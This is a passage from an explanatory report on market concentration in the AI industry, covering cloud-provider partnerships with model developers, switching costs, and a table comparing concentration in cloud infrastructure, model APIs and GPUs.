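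A cloud company can also use a partnership to keep a model away from its competitors. If the best model were available only on Azure, it would win business for Azure, and customers with data there would be slow to switch when a better model appeared elsewhere. However, according to Platformonomics, Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their partnership in late 2024 to make it non-exclusive, and Microsoft also slowed its building of data centres at that time. S&P Global notes that Microsoft introduced its own language model in August 2025, so it was also reducing its dependence on OpenAI.

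Developers without such a partner have to raise money from investors who get none of it back as cloud revenue, and they may have to rent chips from companies that own stakes in their rivals. The OECD warns that preferential partnerships could give a handful of companies a lasting advantage. The likely result is several well-funded developers and few new ones. Partnerships haven't kept market shares equal even among the well-funded developers.

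Customers' use of AI can also strengthen the cloud companies' position. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that customers who invest in AI also buy more of AWS's ordinary computing, storage and networking. The European Commission found that AWS and Azure keep much of the extra demand that AI creates. A customer might choose a cloud provider for its AI models and stay long after another provider has better ones, because moving data is expensive.

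### What best explains the differences

| Market | HHI | Leader | What slows a change of leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure worldwide, 2026 | About 1,350 | Amazon, for over a decade | High switching costs and the time it takes to build data centres |
| Model APIs for American companies, 2026 | About 4,070 | Anthropic, which overtook OpenAI | Moderate switching costs, and chip shortages at times |
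| GPUs, 2023 | At least 8,100 | Nvidia | Software written for Nvidia's chips and limited manufacturing capacity |

Whether a product is physical is a poor guide to how concentrated its market is. GPUs are physical products, like trucks, yet their market is the most concentrated of the three. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different years and regions, but those differences can't explain a gap as large as the one between GPUs and cloud computing.

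Economies of scale do not fully explain the differences either. All three markets have them, yet Amazon has lost share while remaining the largest cloud provider. Like training costs, economies of scale limit the number of firms without making one dominant.

A better product helps a company most when the company can get enough capacity to serve the customers it attracts. Nvidia can order more chips from a manufacturer that also serves its rivals, and an AI developer can rent more computing power from several cloud companies. But a cloud company usually has to build data centres or wait for someone else to finish them, which gives its competitors time to catch up.

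Switching costs mainly affect how long a company stays ahead. If AWS fell behind in quality, it would probably keep most of its current customers for years. If another company's chips became clearly better than Nvidia's, the largest buyers could adapt their software and start moving their orders as soon as manufacturers had the capacity to make the new chips.
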